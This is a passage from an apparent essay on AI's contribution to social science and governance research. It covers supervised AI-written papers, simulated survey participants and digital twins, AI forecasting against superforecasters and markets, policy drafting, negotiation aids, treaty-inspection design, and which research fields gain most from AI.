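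The 16% figure makes the supervised version look more productive than it was, because Zhu and colleagues counted it as a success when the person rejected a paper. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research out of circulation. But 35% of the supervised runs lacked a credible causal argument, so at most 65 of the 100 can have produced a sound paper, compared with 28 for the unsupervised version. The experts weren't told which version they were judging, but a record that ended with a person's refusal would have shown them that it was the supervised one.

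Zhu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to separate the effect of human approval from that of the fixed programs. They tested each combination 20 times:

| | Human checkpoints | No human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Both changes helped. The fixed programs alone halved the failure rate, at least as large a reduction as the human checkpoints achieved alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two measures strengthen each other. But the checkpoints cut the failure rate by 25 percentage points without the fixed programs and by only 15 with them, which suggests that the two measures catch some of the same mistakes. Each group had only 20 runs, so neither interpretation is well supported.

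Unsupervised runs failed most often on a population register from China's Qing dynasty, the dataset that appears least in published research. They failed 88% of the time on that register, compared with 64% on UK Biobank, a very widely used collection of British health data. This fits Zampa's finding about familiar topics, although the other two datasets don't clearly fit the pattern. Supervision cut the failure rate on the Qing register to 16%.

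Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long the person spent on each decision, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the checkpoints took. A run took the computer 20 to 25 minutes and cost around a dollar. At that speed, reading a causal argument carefully enough to reject it could take longer than producing the whole paper.

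## Can simulated people replace surveys and experiments?

AI can analyse a dataset in minutes, but collecting the data from people still takes weeks or months. In early 2025, a group at Columbia University put about 500 questions to a sample of Americans in four rounds over five weeks. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first round, 2,058 completed the last and earned $37 each. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used their answers to build simulated participants, which are language models prompted or trained to answer as a given person or group would. If these gave the same answers as real people, researchers could skip recruitment and finish many studies in a day.

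### How a simulated participant works

In the simplest version, a researcher writes a short profile, such as "a 45-year-old Republican with a degree who lives in Ohio", and asks a language model to answer a survey question as that person. The researcher then repeats this with many profiles, whose mix of traits matches the population's, to produce a simulated survey.

A digital twin is a simulated participant based on one real person. Its prompt contains what that person has already said, which in the Columbia studies was about 128,000 characters of survey answers. Researchers then ask the person and the twin the same new question and compare their answers.

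In an experiment, a real participant usually sees only one version of the material, so researchers have to compare different people. A simulated participant can respond to both. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which simulated an inflation survey with and without information about the economy, counts this among the method's biggest advantages.

But changing one detail of a prompt can also change what the model assumes about what the prompt leaves out. In a pricing study, the Columbia twins bought less as prices rose, as people do, but their demand was abnormal when a product was free. Perhaps the model treated a price of zero as a sign that something was wrong with the product.

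### The first large tests

Two studies from 2024 made the idea popular. One of them, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments involving 105,165 people. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

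Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, simulated 1,052 real Americans using transcripts of two-hour interviews with them. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the simulations matched people's answers 69% of the time. The people themselves repeated their own answers 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later. The study's best-known result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people, is the first figure divided by the second. But random guessing would have matched 27% of the answers, and the simulations closed about 77% of the gap between guessing and the people's own consistency.

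The same adjustment matters more for the Columbia twins. They were 71.7% accurate on questions held back from their prompts, or 88% of the 81.7% scored by people's own repeat answers. Random answers scored 59.2%, so the twins closed only about 56% of the gap between random answers and people's repeat answers.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) advises researchers to state the level at which they are testing a digital twin, because a twin can pass at one level and fail at another. For example, a simulation might predict a policy's average effect well but poorly predict which groups the policy affects or what one person will do.

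### Average effects

Simulations have done best at predicting which treatments work on average. The later version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, by Hewitt and colleagues, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have relied entirely on remembering the results. The economist Steve Bickley, who reports that the study appeared in *Nature*, warns that predicting people's responses isn't the same as understanding people.

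Some evidence also comes from field experiments, which measure what people do outside surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested language models' predictions for 276 field experiments and found them right 78% of the time. The predictions were less accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects in research on how AI affects society.

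The size of an effect is much harder to predict than its direction or rank. Park and colleagues compared simulated and real results for five experiments in a revised version of their study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. The effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92, but the best-informed simulations typically made the effects 4.9 times too large. Simulations given only people's demographic details made them 8.2 times too large. The correlation is high despite these errors because it doesn't fall when every prediction is too large by the same factor.

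If a simulation exaggerates an effect, researchers who use it to plan a real experiment could recruit far too few people. The number of participants a study needs is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the effect size. If the simulated effect is 4.9 times too large, the planned sample will be about 24 times too small. A study that needs 1,200 participants would have only 50 and would probably miss the effect.

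Simulated people sometimes fail to show an effect found in real people, or show the reverse. When Toubia and colleagues repeated classic experiments on errors in judgement, the twins reproduced six of the ten between-group results that had held up among the real participants. One failure concerned sunk costs. People tend to keep using something because they have already paid for it, but the twins did the opposite.

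The twins could also be badly wrong about how common a choice was. Participants imagined a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that realistic answers don't show that a simulation can estimate a treatment's effect.

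### Who is affected

Suppose a government wants to send a letter offering retraining to workers whose jobs AI may replace. Half of the workers have degrees. Among real workers, the letter would raise enrolment by 10 percentage points for those with degrees and lower it by 2 points for those without, perhaps because it reads like a notice of dismissal. The average effect would be (10 − 2) ÷ 2 = 4 points.

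A simulation might predict that enrolment falls by 1 point among workers with degrees and rises by 9 points among the rest, on the theory that people with fewer options will welcome the offer. The average prediction is (−1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 4 points, which is correct. But if the government then writes only to workers without degrees to save money, their enrolment will fall by 2 points instead of rising by 9. Checking the average would not reveal the mistake, because any two effects that add up to 8 have the same average.

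These numbers are invented, but Park and colleagues found a similar problem. Their simulations showed 12 differences in how strongly subgroups responded to the experiments, and 11 did not appear among the real participants. Small subgroups make true differences hard to detect, so a few of the 11 might be real. Even so, a researcher with only the simulation would have had little chance of identifying the one difference that the real participants also showed.

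Simulations tend to exaggerate how much a person's group explains their attitudes. Among Park and colleagues' participants, attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with political ideology. In simulations based on demographic details, the correlation was 0.57, so ideology predicted simulated people's opinions much better than real people's. Adding each person's interview and survey answers reduced the correlation to 0.38.

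Predicting how groups differ in their ordinary opinions is easier than predicting how their reactions to something new will differ. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model on more than 12 million published results for groups such as age bands and regions in about 40 European countries. On newer rounds of the same kinds of survey, the model correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the group differences. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got 79% to 83%, which is statistically about the same, and a simple model that assumed each group would differ from the country as it usually does got 77%. Imam's company sells a product built on the trained model and hasn't released the model or its training data, so others can't fully reproduce the result.

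All of these models also received the real national answer to each question. They could help a statistical office estimate how opinions vary between groups that had too few respondents in its survey, but someone would still have to run the survey.

### One person's answers

Digital twins were poor at telling people apart in their largest public test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the Columbia participants. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a news story or apply for a job. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so if a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the twin scores 0.83.

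| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, since the difference between 0.746 and 0.748 could easily be chance. The answers helped somewhat with ranking people, for example by how willing they would be to share a story, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

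The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin study estimated the average human answer about as accurately as asking ten people would.

Part of the problem is that people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using real participants' answers to that question. Even when the model was trained on 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins hadn't seen any answers to the new question, but they ranked people about as well as a statistical model trained on 180 participants. They could therefore be useful for a pilot study.

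Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, but they compared each person's real and simulated answers across many questions. If almost everyone supports clean drinking water and opposes tax fraud, a simulation with no information about a person will get both answers right and score well, even though it can't distinguish that person from anyone else. Peng and colleagues tested how well simulations predicted differences between people on each outcome, which is closer to what a researcher needs when asking who will support a policy.

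The revised study by Park and colleagues gives more reason to think that personal information helps. Simulations that used both the interview and survey answers matched the person they simulated on 72.8% of General Social Survey questions, compared with 61% for those that used only demographic details. The people themselves answered consistently 79.5% of the time. The newer model may explain some of the difference from the Columbia result. Another likely reason is that the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and good clues to another four in ten, whereas Peng and colleagues' new studies were often less related to anything in the twins' prompts.

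Personal information didn't help Park and colleagues predict people's choices in five economic games with real payments. None of the prompted simulations predicted individual choices more accurately than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

### Societies that AI has changed

The hardest problem for research on advanced AI is that many important questions are about conditions nobody has experienced. A digital twin built from a woman's answers in 2025 might predict how she would vote that year, but it has no information about how she would change after ten years without paid work in a town where nobody else had a job either.

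The twins did worse when they couldn't draw on published results. People often stay with a preselected option, which psychologists call a default effect. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but failed to reproduce it in a new one. They had probably learned from published research what people do in the classic version.

Simulated people can also misrepresent attitudes to AI. The twins were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts and found online targeting less intrusive. They were better than average at ranking people on questions about technology, so they might correctly identify who dislikes an AI manager most while underestimating how many people dislike one.

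A test of Imam's model on a planned metro closure shows how much a simulation can depend on past data. The model was given a standard estimate of how travellers respond to delays, which on its own implied that 9.3% of affected riders would drive, travel less or change their travel times. The model adjusted this to 11.8%. Without the estimate, it predicted 45%, and its answers hardly changed with the length of the delay. The closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody knows which figure is best, but Imam has recorded the prediction so that others can check it later. Transport planners can start from evidence about earlier delays, but nobody has a comparable figure for the end of most paid work.

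Simulating people one at a time would also miss how they affect one another and the AI systems around them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing models of behaviour can't by themselves describe societies in which people and AI systems adapt to each other. It proposes experiments in which real people interact with AI agents and researchers vary the share of agents in the group. In earlier experiments of this kind, a few bots that behaved partly at random helped people coordinate. Such experiments can create conditions that don't yet exist elsewhere, but only briefly, and the participants return to an ordinary society afterwards.

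### Training a model only on the past

Researchers could test how well language models predict unfamiliar societies by checking their predictions against changes that have already happened. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud proposed training language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950. Researchers could then ask such a model how people would respond to television or the contraceptive pill and compare its predictions with what happened. If the method worked, a current model might help governments compare the likely results of different policies.

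An ordinary model is useless for this test because its training data includes history books. Even a model trained on old text could learn the answer from a modern introduction to an old book, so researchers would have to clean the data carefully. There is also far less text from before 1950 than from today, and a failure might only show that the model was weak. Success would be hard to interpret too, because people changed much more slowly after television than they might after AI takes over most work. Duvenaud described this research as early-stage.

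Existing tests cover much shorter gaps. Imam tested his model on survey results collected after the release of the language model it was built on, though 85% of these results came from questions that had also appeared in earlier surveys. His model was more accurate than the national average alone. But it was less accurate than the two Claude models, and less accurate than assuming that each group still differed from the national average by as much as it had last time. These results are better evidence about keeping familiar surveys up to date than about predicting a transformed society.

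### Faster research with real people

AI can also shorten data collection without replacing the participants. Park and colleagues built an AI interviewer to produce the transcripts for their simulations. It asked people by voice about their lives and opinions, following a script written by sociologists and improvising follow-up questions. It conducted 1,052 interviews of about two hours each. A person doing four a day would have needed 263 working days, while copies of an AI interviewer can run at the same time.

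In a pilot, the AI's transcripts were as useful for predicting people's answers as those from trained human interviewers. This doesn't show that the AI would be as good at noticing and pursuing something unexpected, which is often why sociologists interview people. Park and colleagues say that such interviews don't replace qualitative research. Anthropic has also used AI to interview people, including 1,250 in a project from December 2025.

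Simulated answers can also be useful inside a real experiment. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated samples unreliable replacements for people, and studies using a model's predictions as extra measurements. Researchers have the model predict each participant's answer, then use the predictions to remove some of the variation between people from the results. Real people still supply every outcome, so a bad prediction does little harm and doesn't bias the estimated effect.

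The reduction in participants depends on the correlation r between predictions and real answers. By the standard formula, an experiment that would have needed 1,000 participants needs about 1,000 × (1 − r²). That is still 961 people at the twins' average correlation of 0.197, but it would be 510 at a correlation of 0.7.

Interviews are useful for studying how AI changes society because researchers can repeat them as the changes happen. They could interview the same workers every few months while an employer automates their jobs, and learn things no model could have found in older text. Keeping people in such a study would be difficult. The Columbia group lost 18% of its participants in five weeks, even though it paid a bonus to those who stayed.

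## What can AI contribute to research on governance?

Governance researchers try to work out what a law or treaty would do before anyone adopts it. Much of this is forecasting, and researchers have tested AI more thoroughly on forecasting than on other governance work, because they can score a forecast about next month when the month is over. AI can also collect evidence on past policies, look for loopholes in a draft law, search for terms that opposing sides could accept and help design inspections, but success at these tasks is harder to measure. For some strategic questions, such as whether countries should build advanced AI jointly or separately, there is no data.

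### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that takes them through a long research process. The blogger Scott Alexander tried one from the company FutureSearch for the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes, the program had started three agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%. It listed several reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against such a mild illness.

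*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) describes a similar system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents work on the same question separately. Each decides what to search for, reads the results, searches again and estimates a probability. A single agent is unreliable because it may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened before). Averaging the agents' answers removes much of this error.

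When another model read all the forecasts and chose a final number, it did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. It worked better to have a supervising agent find the points where the forecasts disagreed and search for facts that might settle them.

The last step corrects for excessive caution. Language models tend to make forecasts that are too close to 50%. They might give 60% when the evidence justifies 85%, so the system moves each forecast further from 50%. Squaring the odds, for example, would turn a forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) into one of about 84% (49 to 9).

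### How forecasts get a score

The usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the true probability of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by saying what they believe. Because the second term depends only on q, even a perfect forecaster would average 0.21 on events with a 70% chance, but about 0.05 on events with a 95% chance. A comparison between forecasters is therefore fair only if they all answer the same questions.

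On 498 such questions, the Bridgewater system scored 0.108 and a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.111. That difference could easily be due to chance. Alur and colleagues also tested the system on a harder set of questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The system scored 0.126 on these, worse than the market's 0.111, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the market alone.

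These events had already happened when the system made its forecasts, so it could have come across the answers. An agent searching for an analysis of Google's share price may find an article that reports the later price. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information in some form. Their checks suggest the problem is small, but forecasting contests about future events avoid it altogether.

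### AI against the best human forecasters

One such contest is ForecastBench, which Epoch AI describes as continuously updated with new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to its report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

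The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute estimates how they would do on newer questions. It planned to bring them back in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is reasonable because its claim that teams beat individuals is based on randomised trials.

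It also suggests that some systems may copy the market prices they see. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price, and that none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, clearly beat it.

An AI forecaster that only copies market prices can't predict the effects of a law that a researcher has just thought of, because nobody is trading on those effects. Alur and colleagues tested their system without market prices on 76 questions from prediction platforms. It scored 0.085, compared with 0.096 for the prices themselves (lower is better), so a good system can do more than copy prices. But 76 questions is a small sample, and the same system did worse than the busier markets.

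Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a fresher comparison. Its paid human experts, called Pros, answer the same questions as AI bots, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros and of the ten best bots, then compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

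| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. At −0.26, the teams are nearly level, and the difference is far from statistically significant.

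The best individual Pros still have an edge over the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer tournament, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Bots have also started to win open contests. On 5 September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict building data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, so the Metaculus tournaments with Pros are a stricter test.

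Together these results are good evidence that AI has roughly caught up with expert forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The cup covers only four months, but many institutions need forecasts several years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better over longer periods, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

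### What would a policy do?

Evidence on whether AI can predict the effects of policies is newer. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the size of effects from the plans that economists had registered for their studies. The results came out only after the models' training data ended. The models' predictions were much more accurate than assuming either no effect or the average effect in other papers. Their uncertainty ranges contained the real result about as often as they should have, and were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

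This is encouraging because simulated participants tend to exaggerate effects several times over. Asking a model directly how large an effect will be may work better than asking it to play the people affected, although no one has compared the two methods on the same studies here. The plans also described studies that economists were able to run, whereas the effects of a treaty between nuclear powers can't be measured against a control group.

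Governments mostly want to know what will happen if they do something. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. Researchers at the institute told the blog's Scott Alexander that they expected gradual improvement, and that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters.

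Even an accurate conditional forecast can make a good law look bad. Suppose dangerous and calm years are equally common, and a parliament passes an AI safety law in 80% of dangerous years but only 20% of calm ones. The chance of a serious accident is:

| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous year | 30% | 40% |
| Calm year | 5% | 10% |

The law reduces the risk of an accident from 40% to 30% in dangerous years and from 10% to 5% in calm ones. But 80% of the years with the law are dangerous, so their average risk is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. Only 20% of the years without it are dangerous, so their average risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. A forecaster who correctly estimates the risk will therefore give a higher number if the law passes than if it doesn't, even though the law makes accidents less likely. Half of all years are dangerous, so the average risk would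 be 17.5% if parliament passed the law every year and 25% if it never did.

A forecaster can deal with this by making separate forecasts for dangerous and calm years. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, but Alexander found no studies of how well it works. The forecaster also has to know which factors matter.

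Checking a causal forecast is difficult because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This should show whether AI can tell causes from associations, but it will be weaker evidence of whether AI understands real parliaments.

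### Forecasting AI itself

People planning for advanced AI need forecasts of AI progress, but the usual forecasting methods have done badly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year. Alexander counts this among a series of forecasts that were too low. Some experts reply that forecasters should expect a few such failures, and that these are one failure counted many times, because different AI abilities improve together.

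The other explanation is that good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust only a little. This works when the world changes slowly. For AI, people who extended the trends in computing power and performance have often done better.

More capable models don't necessarily make better forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested models on quantities that grow at an increasing rate but may suddenly change course, as epidemics do. The more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. The tests used a simulated world, so the models couldn't have seen the answers. Many measures of AI progress also grow quickly and could change course, for example if chips ran short. The finding is therefore a reason to be cautious about forecasts of AI progress, which may be the ones governments want most.

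Telling a model to assume rapid progress doesn't help much either. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that the model then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would mean for each. A strategist who asks whether a policy would make sense if superintelligence arrived by 2030 may get higher estimates but little analysis.

### Collecting evidence and drafting laws

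Before proposing a new policy, researchers usually want to know what effects similar policies have had. According to BITSS's *Evidence Aggregation*, a trained person needs five to six hours to extract the results of one study because the numbers are scattered through text and tables. At that rate, 500 studies would take one person well over a year.

BITSS, a research transparency group, and the Global Poverty Research Lab at Northwestern University are building a database of policy effects in poorer countries. A language model extracts each figure, a program checks it against its source, and a second model compares every entry with the paper. Scholars from low- and middle-income countries then review the results. BITSS hasn't yet published figures on accuracy, but the task suits AI because a reviewer can look up any number in the original paper.

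It is less clear how to check a draft law. An agent can find clauses that contradict each other or terms that the draft never defines, and a lawyer can quickly confirm these faults. Checking whether the law covers the right cases takes more judgement.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving an international project a monopoly on training that uses more than a set amount of computing power and aims to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research, or another potentially catastrophic technology. One difficulty, raised by a reader, is how to define "meaningfully" automating AI research. A large model trained to help ordinary programmers, for example, would probably also help AI researchers.

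An agent could write hundreds of such borderline cases and work out how the draft would apply to each one. Legislators could then change the wording if they disagreed with the results. The agent could also look for ways around the rule, such as training a permitted model and letting another company modify it into a forbidden one, a risk that Forethought mentions. Forethought thinks the law could be somewhat vague, as fraud law is, because only a few companies could afford such training and inspectors could watch them closely. Legislators would learn only after the law came into force whether courts and companies read it as its drafters intended.

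### Searching for agreement

Forethought also hopes that AI will find treaties that benefit every party. In the best-known experiment on finding common ground, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system with members of the public. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and published the results in *Science* in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

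Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model used the opinions to draft several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system used their criticisms to write and choose a revised version.

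Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions moved closer together during the process. The mediators were ordinary participants with no special training, so this small lead doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced diplomat. The successful statements included minority criticisms as well as the majority's view.

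The voting rule builds a value judgement into the system. Suppose three members of a group rank three statements A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the kind of rule used in the Habermas Machine would choose A, although two of the five members rank it last. A rule that gives two points for a first place and one for a second would choose B by 7 points to 6, and no one ranks B last. An AI can apply either rule, but people have to decide whether majority support matters more than avoiding strong opposition.

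Governments have since tried language models on a simpler version of this task. In 2025 the British government reported on a tool called Consult, which sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes. The themes closely matched those that officials identified. The tool helps officials see what the public thinks, but it doesn't look for a compromise.

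With a treaty, the parties also have reasons to lie. If negotiators have six issues to settle and five options for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible agreements. An AI that knew what each side wanted could check them all for one that both sides prefer to no treaty. But a government that expects the AI to split the benefits evenly will be tempted to exaggerate what it would give up. Forethought argues that countries should nonetheless welcome a rival having such a tool, because both gain from a better deal. This makes the tool unusual among powerful AI applications, though a rival could also use the same skills to bargain harder.

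### Designing inspections

Developing a method for verifying a treaty can partly be turned into a task with checkable results. Researchers could run permitted and forbidden training in a test data centre, record its power use and network traffic, and have agents develop a detector for the forbidden runs. Other agents could try to disguise those runs, for instance by splitting them into smaller ones. Each side would get a score, much as the agents in Anthropic's alignment experiments did.

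Enforcing a treaty on AI training would take more than a detector that scores well on tests. Suppose a detector catches 99% of forbidden runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of permitted ones. If companies carry out 1,000 large training runs a year and two are forbidden, the detector will flag about two forbidden runs and ten permitted ones, so only about one accusation in six will be correct. Governments would need a way to investigate flagged runs without exposing trade secrets or starting a diplomatic crisis, and designing that procedure requires knowledge of how states behave as well as how chips work.

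The agents would also find only the methods of evasion that the test allowed, while a real state could build a secret data centre or bribe an inspector. And a government is unlikely to trust a detector that its rival's AI designed, so both sides would probably want to repeat the tests with their own models. Forethought instead proposes relying partly on people, by placing supervisors inside companies. It also expects that whistleblowers could expose a company that tried to escape oversight.

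### From a finding to a decision

Accurate research helps only if someone acts on it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, suggests that figuring out how to use forecasts may now be the harder problem. A minister who learns that a bill has a 30% chance of preventing a shortage of skilled workers still has to decide whether that is worth the cost. Alexander also says that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously.

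Public records of AI forecasts could help officials judge how reliable they are. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets AI forecasts and the reasoning behind them beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, so officials can see where the forecasts differ and later check which were right. Mantic, an AI forecasting startup, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, though the article doesn't describe the work or what officials did with it.

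Acting on a forecast can also change whether it comes true. If a government gives up on a treaty because an AI gave it a 10% chance of success, the treaty will fail and the forecast will look accurate. A warning of unrest will look wrong if it leads officials to prevent the unrest. Alur and colleagues note that forecasting becomes harder when predictions influence events, and advice to governments is meant to influence them.

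The case for using AI despite these limits is that it is cheap and fast. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. At $5 each, $10,000 would buy 2,000 forecasts, enough for a ministry to compare 200 versions of a policy on ten outcomes each, where it might previously have studied two or three.

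The version that ranks first will probably look better than it is, as happened with the agents' top-scoring methods in Anthropic's experiments. So the ministry would do well to use AI to reduce 200 options to five, then give those to human experts or try them in a few towns. The ministry would still save less time than the speed of the forecasts suggests, because the rest of the legislative process would take as long as before.

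## Which research areas stand to gain most?

AI speeds up some research areas far more than others, but the areas it speeds up most aren't necessarily those where extra speed does the most good. Using an agent to extend an old voting study in an hour instead of months is an enormous speed-up. Using agents to shorten the design of a treaty on AI training by only a fifth could still be worth more, because the treaty might then be ready before the race it is meant to prevent.

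### Where AI adds the most speed

How much an area gains from AI depends largely on whether anyone can check the results, how soon feedback comes and whether the data exist. The seven areas below are ordered from the largest likely gain to the smallest. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured a speed-up factor for all seven.

| Research area | Can people check the results? | How soon does feedback come? | Do the data exist? |
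|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of existing social data | Mostly, by repeating the analysis | Minutes to days | Yes, for past events |
| Empirical alignment | Often, with benchmarks and hidden tests | Minutes to days | Agents can generate much of it |
| Forecasting | Yes, once the date has passed | Days to years | Plenty on common events, little on rare ones |
| New social experiments | Yes, by repeating the experiment | Weeks to years | No, people have to supply it |
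| Institutional design | Loopholes often, long-term effects rarely | Minutes for a flaw in a draft, years for a law's effects | Few comparable cases |
| Conceptual alignment | Mainly by argument | Perhaps only after a model's release | Few experts and few good examples |
| Philosophy | Mainly by argument | No experiment settles most questions | Many texts, few agreed answers |

Institutional design is hard to rank because it covers such different tasks. Carlsmith expects chip-based methods for monitoring computing power to be easier to evaluate than conceptual alignment research. It would be much harder to test whether rival states would keep to a treaty.

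Empirical alignment research may also belong lower in the ranking. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. More measurements won't resolve the conflict until someone works out what each number measures. In the same discussion, Carlsmith conceded that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

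Philosophy could progress quickly with AI. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that it mostly needs no physical experiments, so philosophers don't have to wait a year for participants to finish a study. But people still have to judge the arguments, which would limit the speed-up unless they trusted AI to do that too.

### What publication records show

The largest comparison of fields comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To recognise AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before ChatGPT and compared the words in the two versions. They then looked for authors whose abstracts began to show the word patterns typical of GPT-3.5's versions, and compared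 these authors' output with that of similar authors whose abstracts didn't.

Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, by 52.9% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and by 59.8% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The chatbots of the time probably helped mainly with writing, so the larger rise on SSRN may not mean that AI speeds up research most in fields that rely on argument. In line with this, output on SSRN rose by 88.9% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. That gap is wider than the gap between SSRN and arXiv, so the figures may reflect the difficulty of writing in English more than the speed of research.

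Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. An author who posts many papers in a month gives the detector more chances to flag one, which can make a busy month look like an effect of AI. The data also end before coding agents became useful, so the effect today could be much larger.

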